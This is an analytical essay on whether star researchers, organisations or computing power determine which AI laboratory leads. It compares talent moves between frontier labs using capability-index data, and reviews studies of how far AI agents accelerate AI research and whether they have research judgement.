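People who move as a group keep some of the skills and working relationships specific to their team, which may be why analysts who brought colleagues along kept their rankings. A new employer can avoid much of the usual decline in performance by hiring several people who already work well together. But some of the advantage may come from the employer, because a bank that hires an entire team has usually committed more money to making it succeed.

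The collapse of the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert in February 1990 is a rough test. Its staff had to find new jobs whether or not they had passed their peak, which removes one source of bias. Arthur Kirsch, who ran the bank's share-trading business, took 70 professionals with him to the US arm of a British bank, County NatWest. Most of the stars left in less than two years, and Kirsch himself resigned in December 1992. Barclays' investment bank hired another 40 star analysts and salespeople from Drexel, and less than a year later it asked the head of the division to step down because of losses.

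The members of these groups still worked together, but their new employers were trying to break into the American market and couldn't offer what a large Wall Street bank could. A team that moves together may keep its way of working and still be unable to replace what its old company provided. But Groysberg and colleagues chose these cases to argue against hiring stars, so the cases don't show how often such moves fail.

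A group of AI researchers would have the same difficulty if it moved to a company with few chips or poor training software. The group could overcome this with enough money from investors, but building the software and getting a large cluster to run reliably would still take time.

### Too many stars in one team

Groysberg, Polzer and Elfenbein (2011) found in *Too Many Cooks Spoil the Broth* that groups of Wall Street analysts benefited from having some stars (high-status analysts), but each additional star helped less, and beyond a certain proportion, more stars made the group less effective. The pattern was strongest when the stars covered only a few industries. The likely reason is that analysts with similar expertise failed to combine their work well.

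The search model that Epoch AI describes would predict the shrinking benefit but not the harm. Explaining the decline among analysts requires some drawback to having several stars, such as rivalry over status or resources.

The study adjusted for how well each member performed individually, so the decline means that a group with too many stars did worse than one would expect from the quality of its members. It might still have done better than a group of ordinary people.

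The number of stars in an AI laboratory probably matters less than whether they want to do the same work. Five leading researchers who work on training data, chips, reasoning, safety and robotics can each run their own programme, but if all five want to design the next large training run, those who lose the argument may be the next to resign.

### When hiring a star should work

The stars' performance also depended on what the bank hired them to do. Of the stars in the analyst study, 37% came to start new businesses and 17% to strengthen existing teams, and their performance fell the most. The other 46% replaced someone who had left, and their performance didn't fall. Groysberg and colleagues think that a replacement fills a vacancy and can use the resources around it, while a star who starts a new business has few resources, and one who joins a complete team has to compete for a place in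 it.

Only three of the 24 banks studied closely managed to integrate stars. Goldman Sachs, which integrated many of its recruits, consulted its sales and trading departments before hiring a star and had them prepare for her specialty before she arrived.

Together with the evidence from science, this suggests six conditions that outsiders could at least partly check at an AI laboratory.

| Hiring a star is more likely to work if... | What to check |
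|---|---|
| she gets at least as many resources as before | Experiment compute per researcher at both laboratories when she moves |
| close colleagues come with her | How many of her frequent co-authors join within a few months |
| she fills a gap in work that is already going on | Whether the laboratory had a working group in her specialty, and whether its leader had left |
| the laboratory can still hire | Whether people who join after her have better records than those who joined before |
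| few other stars want the same job | How many senior recruits share her specialty, and whether existing staff lose chips or resign |
| she stays | Whether she is still there after two years, and whether she has contributed to a released model |

The last condition is hard to meet. Around 36% of the star analysts left their new bank within three years, and another 29% left in the two years after that. If AI researchers also needed two years to regain their old performance, many would leave soon after they had become fully useful, and none would recover in time to overturn a one-month lead. AI projects move faster than that, so the delay may be much shorter. It should be measurable from a laboratory's release dates and author lists.

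If a laboratory met all six conditions and still gained no ground on its rivals, that would be strong evidence that a few researchers don't decide who leads. If a laboratory put a dozen unconnected stars into a new unit and failed, the evidence would be much weaker, because the same people might have succeeded elsewhere.

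## What departures and hiring at AI laboratories have shown

Since 2020, prominent researchers have left OpenAI, Google and xAI to join rivals or start their own companies. If a few researchers determine who leads, a laboratory should lose ground when they leave, and the laboratories they join or start should move up. If organisations determine who leads, a well-run laboratory should carry on much as before, and recruits should help most when they already know how to work together. If computing power determines who leads, laboratories should rank by how many chips they have, and famous founders with few chips should stay behind.

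Epoch AI's scores for the Epoch Capabilities Index run from January 2023 to mid-August 2026, so most of these cases can be followed on one scale. The figures below compare a laboratory's best released model on a given date with the best from any other company. Gaps in months show how long the leading laboratory had been above the other's level.

| Laboratory and event | At the time | One year later | Two years later | August 15, 2026 |
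|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI loses Ilya Sutskever, May 2024 | 1.6 points ahead (1 month) | 2.4 ahead (1 month) | 5.8 ahead (3 months) | 0.8 behind (2 months) |
| Google regains Noam Shazeer, August 2024 | 2.8 behind (4 months) | 1.7 behind (4 months) | 7.9 behind (8 months) | 5.4 behind (5 months) |
| Thinking Machines starts, February 2025 | No model | No model | Not yet known | 12.3 behind (10 months) |
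| Meta starts its superintelligence laboratory, June 2025 | 14.5 behind (10 months) | 9.9 behind (7 months) | Not yet known | 7.3 behind (6 months) |
| xAI loses Igor Babuschkin, August 2025 | 3.1 behind (4 months) | 6.3 behind (6 months) | Not yet known | 6.3 behind (6 months) |

Most scores have a margin of error of two or three points, so the smallest gaps could easily be due to chance. Other judges may also rank the models differently. When GPT-5.2 Pro was five points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 on this index, the forecasting company FutureSearch thought the Claude model was probably the best overall.

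### The group that founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research when he left in December 2020. Several of the colleagues who founded Anthropic with him had worked on GPT-3, then the most capable language model, and 14 other OpenAI researchers eventually followed him. Anthropic had much less money for chips than OpenAI. It raised $124 million in its first funding round in May 2021, while Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI two years earlier.

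Epoch AI's table starts too late to show where the two companies stood one and two years after the split, but OpenAI was clearly ahead. It released ChatGPT 23 months after Amodei left, when Anthropic had no public model. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and led the index for almost a year. Claude 2, released in July 2023, scored 6.7 points lower. Anthropic first reached the top in February 2024, more than three years after its founders left OpenAI, when Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by a statistically meaningless 0.3 points.

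Losing some of its best people did not stop OpenAI from building the longest lead on record. It might have led for even longer if they had stayed.

The case for star researchers looks stronger from Anthropic's side. About 15 people started a company that now has the highest-scoring public model on the Artificial Analysis index, though it had only about two-thirds of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. Few other startups have come close. But the founders already knew how to work together, which would also be an advantage under the organisation view. By early 2024 they made up only about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, although they had chosen most of the others and set the direction of the research, so their influence was probably much larger than their share of the staff.

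Anthropic's funding makes it harder to judge how much its founders mattered. Amazon and Google agreed in 2023 to invest billions of dollars in the company, and much of that money paid for chips. The founders' record at OpenAI presumably impressed investors. If so, the founders brought in the computing power that made their later success possible, and comparing laboratories cannot show how Anthropic would have done with the same people and a tenth of the money.

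### OpenAI's revolt and the departures that followed

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman was back in less than a week.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and most famous researcher, was on the board and had voted to remove Altman. He had helped create the 2012 image-recognition system that convinced much of the field to adopt neural networks. Yet the staff didn't follow him, and he ended up signing their letter. Together, the employees were most of what OpenAI had, so they could force the board to back down in a way no individual researcher could.

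This is good evidence that the staff had collective bargaining power, but weaker evidence about who makes the models good. Almost any company would be in serious trouble if nine-tenths of its employees left. The board may have feared losing 50 crucial people among the 700, or feared losing all of them equally. Employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. The threat was credible largely because Microsoft had promised them jobs and owned the chips they would need. Hardly anybody left, so nobody found out how well the group would have done elsewhere or how quickly OpenAI could have replaced it.

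Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. John Schulman, a co-founder who had developed one of the main methods of reinforcement learning and led work on ChatGPT, left for Anthropic in August. The chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and two research leaders announced in September that they were leaving too.

OpenAI's lead was wider a year after Sutskever left than on the day he resigned, and wider still after two years. If the company had depended on the people who left, it should have fallen back. Its computing power grew almost 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, which could have hidden a real loss. But rivals were also buying chips very quickly, so OpenAI's growth can explain its wider lead only if it outpaced theirs.

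The people who left also contributed to some of the early success. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, four months after Sutskever's departure, and they put it almost seven points ahead of every other company. OpenAI's credits for o1 name him among about twenty "foundational contributors". The others on that list still had the knowledge he had helped produce. Meta hired at least three of them in 2025, and OpenAI still held first place for most of the following year. By May 2026 it led with models it had developed long after Sutskever left, so a delay in the effects of his departure can't fully explain the result.

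Anthropic took first place in June 2026, a little over two years after he resigned. A leading laboratory will eventually lose first place whoever leaves it, so the prediction that a star's departure will end its lead can be proved wrong only if it sets a time limit. Without one, someone who thinks stars decide could count Anthropic's rise as a late effect of his departure.

Schulman's move to Anthropic is a small test of whether a lab gains ground when a star researcher joins. Anthropic led everyone on the index by about a point when he arrived. He stayed only six months, and a year after his arrival Anthropic was three points behind OpenAI. He may have taught his new colleagues a lot, but any effect isn't visible in the index.

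### Google with and without Noam Shazeer

Noam Shazeer, one of the eight people who wrote the transformer paper, joined Google in 2000 and has left it twice, most recently for OpenAI. Huxiu's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026) attributes his first departure, in 2021, to Google's strict controls and slow approvals, which had held up a chatbot he wanted to release. He co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI. In 2024 Google brought him back through a $2.7 billion technology licensing deal and made him a co-leader of Gemini.

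Google did badly while he was away. Its PaLM 2 model, from May 2023, was more than 11 points behind GPT-4, although that score is very uncertain. But by the time he returned, Google had already cut the gap to less than three points. It had also merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023, so the organisation had changed a great deal.

While Shazeer was there, Google took first place twice, for 16 days in the spring of 2025 and for 23 days later that year, then fell behind again. When he announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for OpenAI, Google was 7.9 points behind Anthropic, a larger gap than on the day he returned. A lack of chips probably doesn't explain this, since Google DeepMind used about a third more computing power than Anthropic at the end of 2025. Google might have fallen even further behind without him, but he didn't bring it a lasting lead, even though it had one of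 the largest collections of chips in the industry.

Google was still competitive four months after Shazeer left for the second time, despite a popular online comment, quoted by Huxiu, that it was finished because Gemini had depended on him alone. Mantell and Stewart reported in Epoch AI's newsletter that Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Claude Fable 5.1, just below the two models that shared first place, and that Google was closer to the frontier than at any time since February. By then Google had also lost John Jumper, who had won a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, to Anthropic. Shazeer had probably worked on Gemini 4 before he left, so Google's models in 2027 will be a better test of how much his absence matters.

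OpenAI put Shazeer in charge of its research on model architecture. Moyo (2026), in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*, quotes Altman calling him "one of the people I have most wanted to work with". In November, GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the two highest-scoring models on the Epoch index. But OpenAI had held first place until June and was less than a point behind the leader in August, so it hardly needed him to reach that position. A new architecture also has to go through many experiments before it reaches a released model, and less than six months is very little time for that.

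Huxiu thinks Shazeer left Google for much the same reason both times. It reports that after he returned, Google still put conversational products through reviews by several departments, which could take months. If so, the way Google is run limited what it could gain from him. But his own announcement praised his Google colleagues and gave no such reason for leaving.

### Meta's superintelligence laboratory

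Meta's hiring in 2025 is the closest thing to an experiment in buying star researchers. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed that April. In June, Meta invested about $15 billion in the data-labelling company Scale AI and put that company's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. Wang's background was in business rather than research, but he and Mark Zuckerberg recruited prominent researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals. Shengjia Zhao became the laboratory's chief scientist. He had helped create ChatGPT, and OpenAI had listed him as a foundational contributor to its o1 model.

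Meta's laboratory spent nine months building its first model, Muse Spark, according to Capital Brief, and released it in April 2026. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reported that it was closing the gap with the leaders in independent tests. Fortune (2026) reported that it scored 89.5% on a difficult science test, below its main rivals' 92.7% to 94.3%, but beat all of them on a health test. By August, Meta had released two updates and cut its gap on the Epoch index from 14.5 points to 7.3.

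That is the largest improvement in any of these cases, and it is fair evidence for the view that stars decide. But much of the original gap existed because Llama 4 wasn't a reasoning model, while the best models of the time were. Compared only with other companies' non-reasoning models, it was less than five points behind. DeepSeek had already shown how quickly a laboratory could add reasoning. Its V3 model scored 133.1, almost the same as the better Llama 4 model, and the reasoning model it built from V3 scored 139.7 less than four weeks later. DeepSeek published the method in January 2025, so a competent team at Meta could probably have recovered several points without any famous recruits.

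Meta also started from an unusually low point, since its Llama 3.1 model had been only one point behind the leader in July 2024. Companies tend to hire heavily after their worst results, and very bad results are often followed by better ones anyway. A fair comparison would need another laboratory that failed just as badly and kept its old staff.

Meta's laboratory also got money and chips along with the recruits, and by the end of 2025 it had almost as much computing power as Anthropic. Its improvement could therefore have come from new people, more computing power or a fresh start. The remaining gap is more informative, because Meta has had stars and plenty of chips for more than a year and still isn't among the top three.

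Meta has had some success since the summer. Wang called Muse Spark 1.3, released in September, competitive with Claude Fable 5.1, though The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* warns that such comparisons are hard to check. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, the newer Muse Wonder passed 6% of attempts, compared with 4.8% for GPT-6 Astra. But Muse Wonder is still far behind the leaders on the much broader Artificial Analysis index.

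The way Meta hired may have made success less likely. It hired people from several companies, many of whom had never worked together, and some soon left. On Wall Street, stars did best when they moved with colleagues or filled a gap in an existing team. So Meta's experience is decent evidence that a company can't buy the lead by hiring individual stars, but weaker evidence of what the same people could do after several years together.

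### Famous founders with fewer chips

Sutskever left OpenAI and started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, and Murati started Thinking Machines in February 2025. Schulman joined Murati as chief scientist. Neither company is among the five that Epoch AI believes had the most computing power in 2025 and 2026, so both probably had less than xAI, the smallest of the five, and may have had far less.

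The first two Thinking Machines models on the index came out in July 2026. The better one, Inkling-Small, scored 150.2, a level OpenAI had passed nine months earlier. The next day, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3. So a group that included some of ChatGPT's creators was well behind both the American leaders and a Chinese company with limited access to chips.

Thinking Machines was about two years younger than Moonshot, though, and Anthropic had released nothing at the same age. It may also be aiming for efficiency rather than first place, which would make sense for a company with few chips. Its Inkling 2 Mini, released in November, scored only 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it was among the best models for the amount of computation it uses.

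The company has also had trouble keeping its founders. Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, Axios reported, and was said to be returning to OpenAI. The case fits the compute view well, but it also fits the organisation view, because a team that loses four of its founders has little time to learn to work together. It fits the star view worst, because if a few exceptional people could make up for a large shortage of chips, this company should have shown some sign of it by now.

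Safe Superintelligence's progress is impossible to judge. The company said at the start that it would release no product before it had built a safe superintelligence, and Epoch AI's table includes no model from it. It could be far behind or have something important that it hasn't released. Its chief executive, Daniel Gross, left for Meta in 2025, and Sutskever took over the job.

### xAI loses its founders

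Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with 11 others, several of them well-known researchers from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI. Two years later, its Grok 4 model scored less than a point below the best model on the index. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, xAI owned most of the chips it used, according to Epoch AI. It had quickly gathered both respected researchers and a lot of chips, so its rise fits the star view and the compute view equally well.

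Then xAI's founders began to leave. Igor Babuschkin, who had led much of the engineering, left in August 2025. By mid-February 2026, at least half of Musk's co-founders were gone, and in March Musk said he was rebuilding the company. A year after Babuschkin left, xAI was 6.3 points behind the leader, about twice as far as before.

xAI is the best case for the view that losing a few people can cost a laboratory its place, but most of its decline came before most of its founders left. When two more founders announced in February 2026 that they were leaving, xAI's highest-scoring model on the index was still Grok 4, and the gap had already reached 9.3 points. A week later, xAI released a model that cut the gap to 4.1 points. The departing founders had probably done much of the work on that model, however, so its success doesn't show that xAI could manage without them.

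People often leave because a laboratory is already in trouble, or because its owner wants to run it differently. Slow progress at xAI could as easily have caused the resignations as resulted from them. SpaceX also took over the company at about the same time, which brought new managers and priorities.

xAI had the least computing power of the five companies in Epoch AI's estimates, so its position fits the compute view. It fits less well with SpaceX's decision to rent some of its chips to Anthropic and Google. A company that believed more chips would put it in front would presumably keep them for its own models.

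### How the three positions score

A position fits a case below if its main prediction came true. It fits in part if only some of that prediction came true, or if another explanation accounts for the result equally well.

| Case | A few researchers | Teams and organisations | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founding | In part | Fits | In part |
| OpenAI's losses in 2024 | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits |
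| Google and Shazeer | Doesn't fit | Fits | In part |
| Meta's hiring | In part | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| Thinking Machines | Doesn't fit | In part | Fits |
| xAI's founders | In part | In part | Fits |

The organisation view fits the evidence best, but partly because it's so flexible. We can credit good organisation when a laboratory survives the loss of its leading researchers, and blame bad organisation when a laboratory full of talent falls behind. Before the results came in, nobody had measured how well these companies were run. The other two views are easier to prove wrong, because reputations and chips are at least partly visible in advance.

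Only two cases distinguish at all clearly between the effect of an organisation and the effect of its computing power. Anthropic overtook a rival with more chips, and Meta, which had almost as many chips as Anthropic, stayed well behind it. Meta spent heavily on people whom the whole industry regarded as stars. Someone who thinks stars decide could still say that Anthropic has better researchers, but only by assuming that the industry is bad at recognising stars.

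Six cases are also far too few to test a theory, since one no better than a coin toss would get at least four right about a third of the time. The cases aren't independent either, because Schulman, Sutskever and Zhao each appear in more than one. People remember these moves because they were dramatic, while dozens of quieter resignations may have had no effect or a larger one.

Laboratories' positions also change a lot when nobody important leaves. Anthropic kept all seven of its co-founders, yet it went from a point ahead in August 2024 to 5.6 points behind a year later, and was back in front the year after that. Across the eight year-long comparisons the index allows for OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic, a laboratory typically gained or lost about four months. The AI Futures Model's account of research taste implied that losing its best researcher would set a laboratory back by at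 most two months over a year, and more plausibly by one to three weeks. Effects of that size would not be visible in these comparisons. Reliably detecting an average loss of one month would require more than a hundred departures, all from laboratories otherwise much like those that lost nobody.

These cases can therefore rule out only very large effects. If losing a leading researcher usually set a laboratory back by a year, OpenAI could hardly have stayed ahead after 2024, and Google could hardly have come so close to the frontier in October 2026.

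In a much larger study of a different question, *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026), Li, Zheng and colleagues used about 535 million employment records to follow people in AI jobs as they moved between companies from 2010 to 2022. They measured how central each company was in the network of these moves. A company that became more central by one standard deviation was worth about 2.3% more the following year, after adjusting for the size of its workforce and other factors.

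The share of AI recruits hired by the top tenth of companies rose from 56% in 2010 to 73% in 2022. But in a typical year, more than a quarter of the American companies most central to the market for AI staff dropped out of the top tenth, compared with less than a tenth for other kinds of jobs.

The 2.3% covers everyone in an AI job, from stars to ordinary programmers, and the companies include banks and carmakers that have never trained a frontier model. It also measures what a company is worth rather than how good its AI is. Some of the effect may run the other way, since investors and job seekers are attracted to companies they expect to do well.

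## Whether AI research agents make a few people matter more or less

An AI agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, writing code, running it and using the results to decide what to do next. Frontier laboratories now use agents in much of their own research, so the people who choose what to work on have far more help than the scientists, inventors and analysts in the older studies did. This could make star researchers matter more or less, and there are good arguments for both.

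Stars could matter more if agents learn to run experiments but not to choose them. Running experiments would take little human work, but research taste would stay scarce, and a laboratory would need a few people who have it to direct a huge amount of automated work. In Epoch AI's example, a star learns something from 30% of her large experiments, and a very good colleague learns something from 20%. If agents and extra chips let each of them run 100 experiments instead of ten, the star's lead would grow from one useful result to ten. That could make her worth much more money, for the same reason that a larger market raises a superstar's pay.

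But she would still be only 50% better than her colleague, so losing her would slow the laboratory by the same percentage as before. The loss grows only if she takes over decisions that other people used to make. With the AI Futures Model's spread of taste, cutting the number of research directors from ten to one tripled the loss, from about 4% of algorithmic progress to 12%. Agents could concentrate decisions in this way, because one person can supervise more work when she doesn't have to manage the people doing it.

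Stars could matter less if agents acquire taste as well. A company can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow, so good judgement would stop being rare, and a company that lost a researcher would still have models with equally good judgement. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* argues that only compute would then limit progress. A company might still gain a lead by keeping the model with the best judgement to itself, but that lead would no longer depend on who worked there.

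### How much agents speed up research

The best evidence comes from METR, an evaluation group whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

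Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

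METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Its researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

If agents have doubled the overall pace, they must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose half of progress used to come from better methods and half from growth in training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need experiment compute to find better methods. If labour and experiment compute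 matter equally and multiply each other, the rate at which methods improve rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much effective labour.

Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the labour speedup at four to nine times, then raises it to perhaps ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. But Cotra's calculation depends heavily on how much the overall pace has risen. If it has risen only 1.3-fold, the same steps give a labour speedup of about 2.6 times.

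A tenfold speedup would also mean that either judgement (choosing and interpreting experiments) takes less than a tenth of a researcher's time or agents already help with it. If judgement took a fifth of her time and agents couldn't help with it, she could never work more than five times as fast, however quickly they did the rest.

Cotra's reasoning also changes the earlier estimates of how far a departure sets a laboratory back. If methods now improve three times as fast while compute grows as before, methods account for three quarters of progress rather than half. Losing a person who directed all of a laboratory's research would then set it back by almost five weeks over a year, instead of three. That assumes she still makes all the important choices. If agents make some of them, the setback could easily be smaller than the original three weeks.

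Small differences between agents could matter just as much. If one laboratory's agents double its research pace and an otherwise equal rival's agents multiply its pace by 1.8, the rival would be about 1.3 months behind after a year.

### Can models predict which proposals experts prefer?

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), who work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, tested one part of research judgement in *TASTE*. Their benchmark measures whether a model can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

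They started with 93 proposals written by people and had Claude Opus 4.6 infer questions that might have prompted them. After discarding poor questions and adding some of their own, they had 45, and Claude wrote three new proposals for each. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them judged each set, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

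Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the others only 53% of the time, barely above chance. The match rose to 68% after discussion when the researcher was strongly confident. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time on the remaining 92 pairs.

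The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. Almost all the others scored close enough to chance that luck could explain their results. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do very well on general tests of agents.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the models, and even Fable 5 did only slightly better than guessing. Some of its errors arose because models tended to choose whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall score, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Removing the question raised the models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason.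 These weaknesses may not last long, since a different prompt or more computing reduces them.

TASTE measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which projects would succeed. A star's most valuable choices might be ones that most of her colleagues would reject, so a model that matched the typical researcher perfectly could still lack what people pay stars for. The low agreement among the researchers is also a problem for the star view, because if experienced people can seldom agree on which proposals are good, a laboratory will struggle to tell whose taste should decide how its chips are used. However, one model wrote all the proposals, and people may agree more when the proposals differ more in quality.

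### Agents with a research question and six days

Choosing between two proposals takes minutes, whereas a research project involves many decisions that depend on earlier results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data that no longer resemble the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its use of the model, and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results.

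Both grades were clear rejections, 2 out of 6 for personas and 1 out of 6 for the detector. But the agents did all the engineering themselves, except for one software bug that the researchers fixed. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators polled by Kirgis and colleagues had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

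The agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with, but the agents tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them when the results were poor. The persona agent had planned about 40 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such detector could work, a conclusion one grader called "a huge leap".

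The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than reconsidering the work. They also ignored instructions as the project went on, exceeded the conference's page limit, and stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent used up its budget in just over two days but made most of the same mistakes.

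These are mostly failures of taste. A researcher who read the agents' notes on the first day could have told them to use real data and to give their best idea a fairer test. If a few such remarks could rescue a project, one good researcher could direct dozens of agents, and her judgement would matter far more than it does today. Nobody gave the agents such advice in this study, so the results don't show how much it would help.

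The study is also limited because it covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Newer models have since replaced every model tested in this study and in TASTE. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' AI research abilities are also getting harder to measure.

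The AI reviewers may matter most for how research agents improve. They raised many of the same objections as the human graders. If models can already recognise weak research, a company could teach agents some of the judgement they lack by training them to produce work that passes review. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

The study is compatible with METR's estimate, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. On such tasks, an agent can try a change, check the score and keep whatever helps. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development is like that and how much needs open-ended research. If most of that development consists of raising known scores, agents may already be able to produce much of a laboratory's progress, and star researchers may matter less than people in the field believe.

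### Low apples and high apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer a way to think about agents that are useful but limited. They compare research to picking apples with a robot that is cheap and fast but can't reach the top of the tree. People can find any improvement, while agents can find only a share λ of them:

improvements left = λ × e^(−r_H × x_H − r_A × x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H × x_H)

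Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find what is left within their reach. The first part of the sum covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the possible improvements and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do (λ = 0.6, with r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1 per million dollars).

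| Spending | Share of all improvements found |
|---|---|
| $2.6 million on people | 23% |
| $2.6 million on agents | 56% |
| $5.2 million on agents | 60% |
| $2.6 million on agents, then $2.6 million on people | 66% |

With the first $2.6 million, agents find as many improvements as people would with $8.1 million. After that, people find more per additional dollar, so the laboratory should switch to them. Doubling the spending on agents would raise the share of improvements found by only four percentage points, because agents have already found nearly all the ones they can. After the switch, progress continues at the speed of the people until a better model arrives. If the next model can find 80% of the improvements, spending $1 million on it adds another 15% of the total, compared with about 4% for the same money spent on people.

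In this model, agents find the easier improvements but don't change how fast people find the rest. If two laboratories have equally good agents, both find the easier improvements, and the one with better researchers then pulls ahead. A star who finds improvements 50% faster than her colleagues makes this later stage 50% faster. But if one laboratory has a better AI model than its rival, its agents can find improvements that the rival's can't, which may matter more than any difference between the two laboratories' researchers.

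A laboratory spends less time waiting for its people when better models arrive more often. A new model has taken first place on Epoch AI's index about every seven weeks, so agents may become more capable before people have found much on their own. Cunningham and Shetty expect frequent releases to make the jumps look like smooth progress. METR's finding of a year of faster improvement would fit that account, but it would also fit the rival view that agents speed up research permanently.

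In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes between May 2024 and the spring of 2026, setting 77 records along the way. Muon, a new training method invented by people, cut the time by 21% in a single record. Two of the four records set with AI help cut it by about 1% each, one by replacing slow code with faster library functions and the other by combining two operations. In a separate experiment, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small model over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they made training roughly 11% faster, though Karpathy didn't consider any groundbreaking.

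Agents can now find more improvements than they could then. Kirgis and colleagues list another 2026 experiment, by the company Prime Intellect, in which agents working on the same contest beat the human baseline. The apple-picking model also leaves out two things that matter in a frontier laboratory: limits on compute for experiments, and the possibility that a person's discovery lets agents find improvements they couldn't find before. A star who made such discoveries would be worth more than the model implies.

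Some forecasters think agents will soon be able to do nearly all AI research work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 if current trends in the company's data continue. In that case, human judgement would stay scarce for less than a year, hardly long enough for a newly hired star to change who leads. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop the acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Forecasts of this kind have also been too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the two people behind the SlowCorp comparison, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

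### One mathematician and Claude

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the pattern of the prime numbers and was probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On November 21, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed it with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026), the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, which would take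 a person 68 years to write at ten pages a day.

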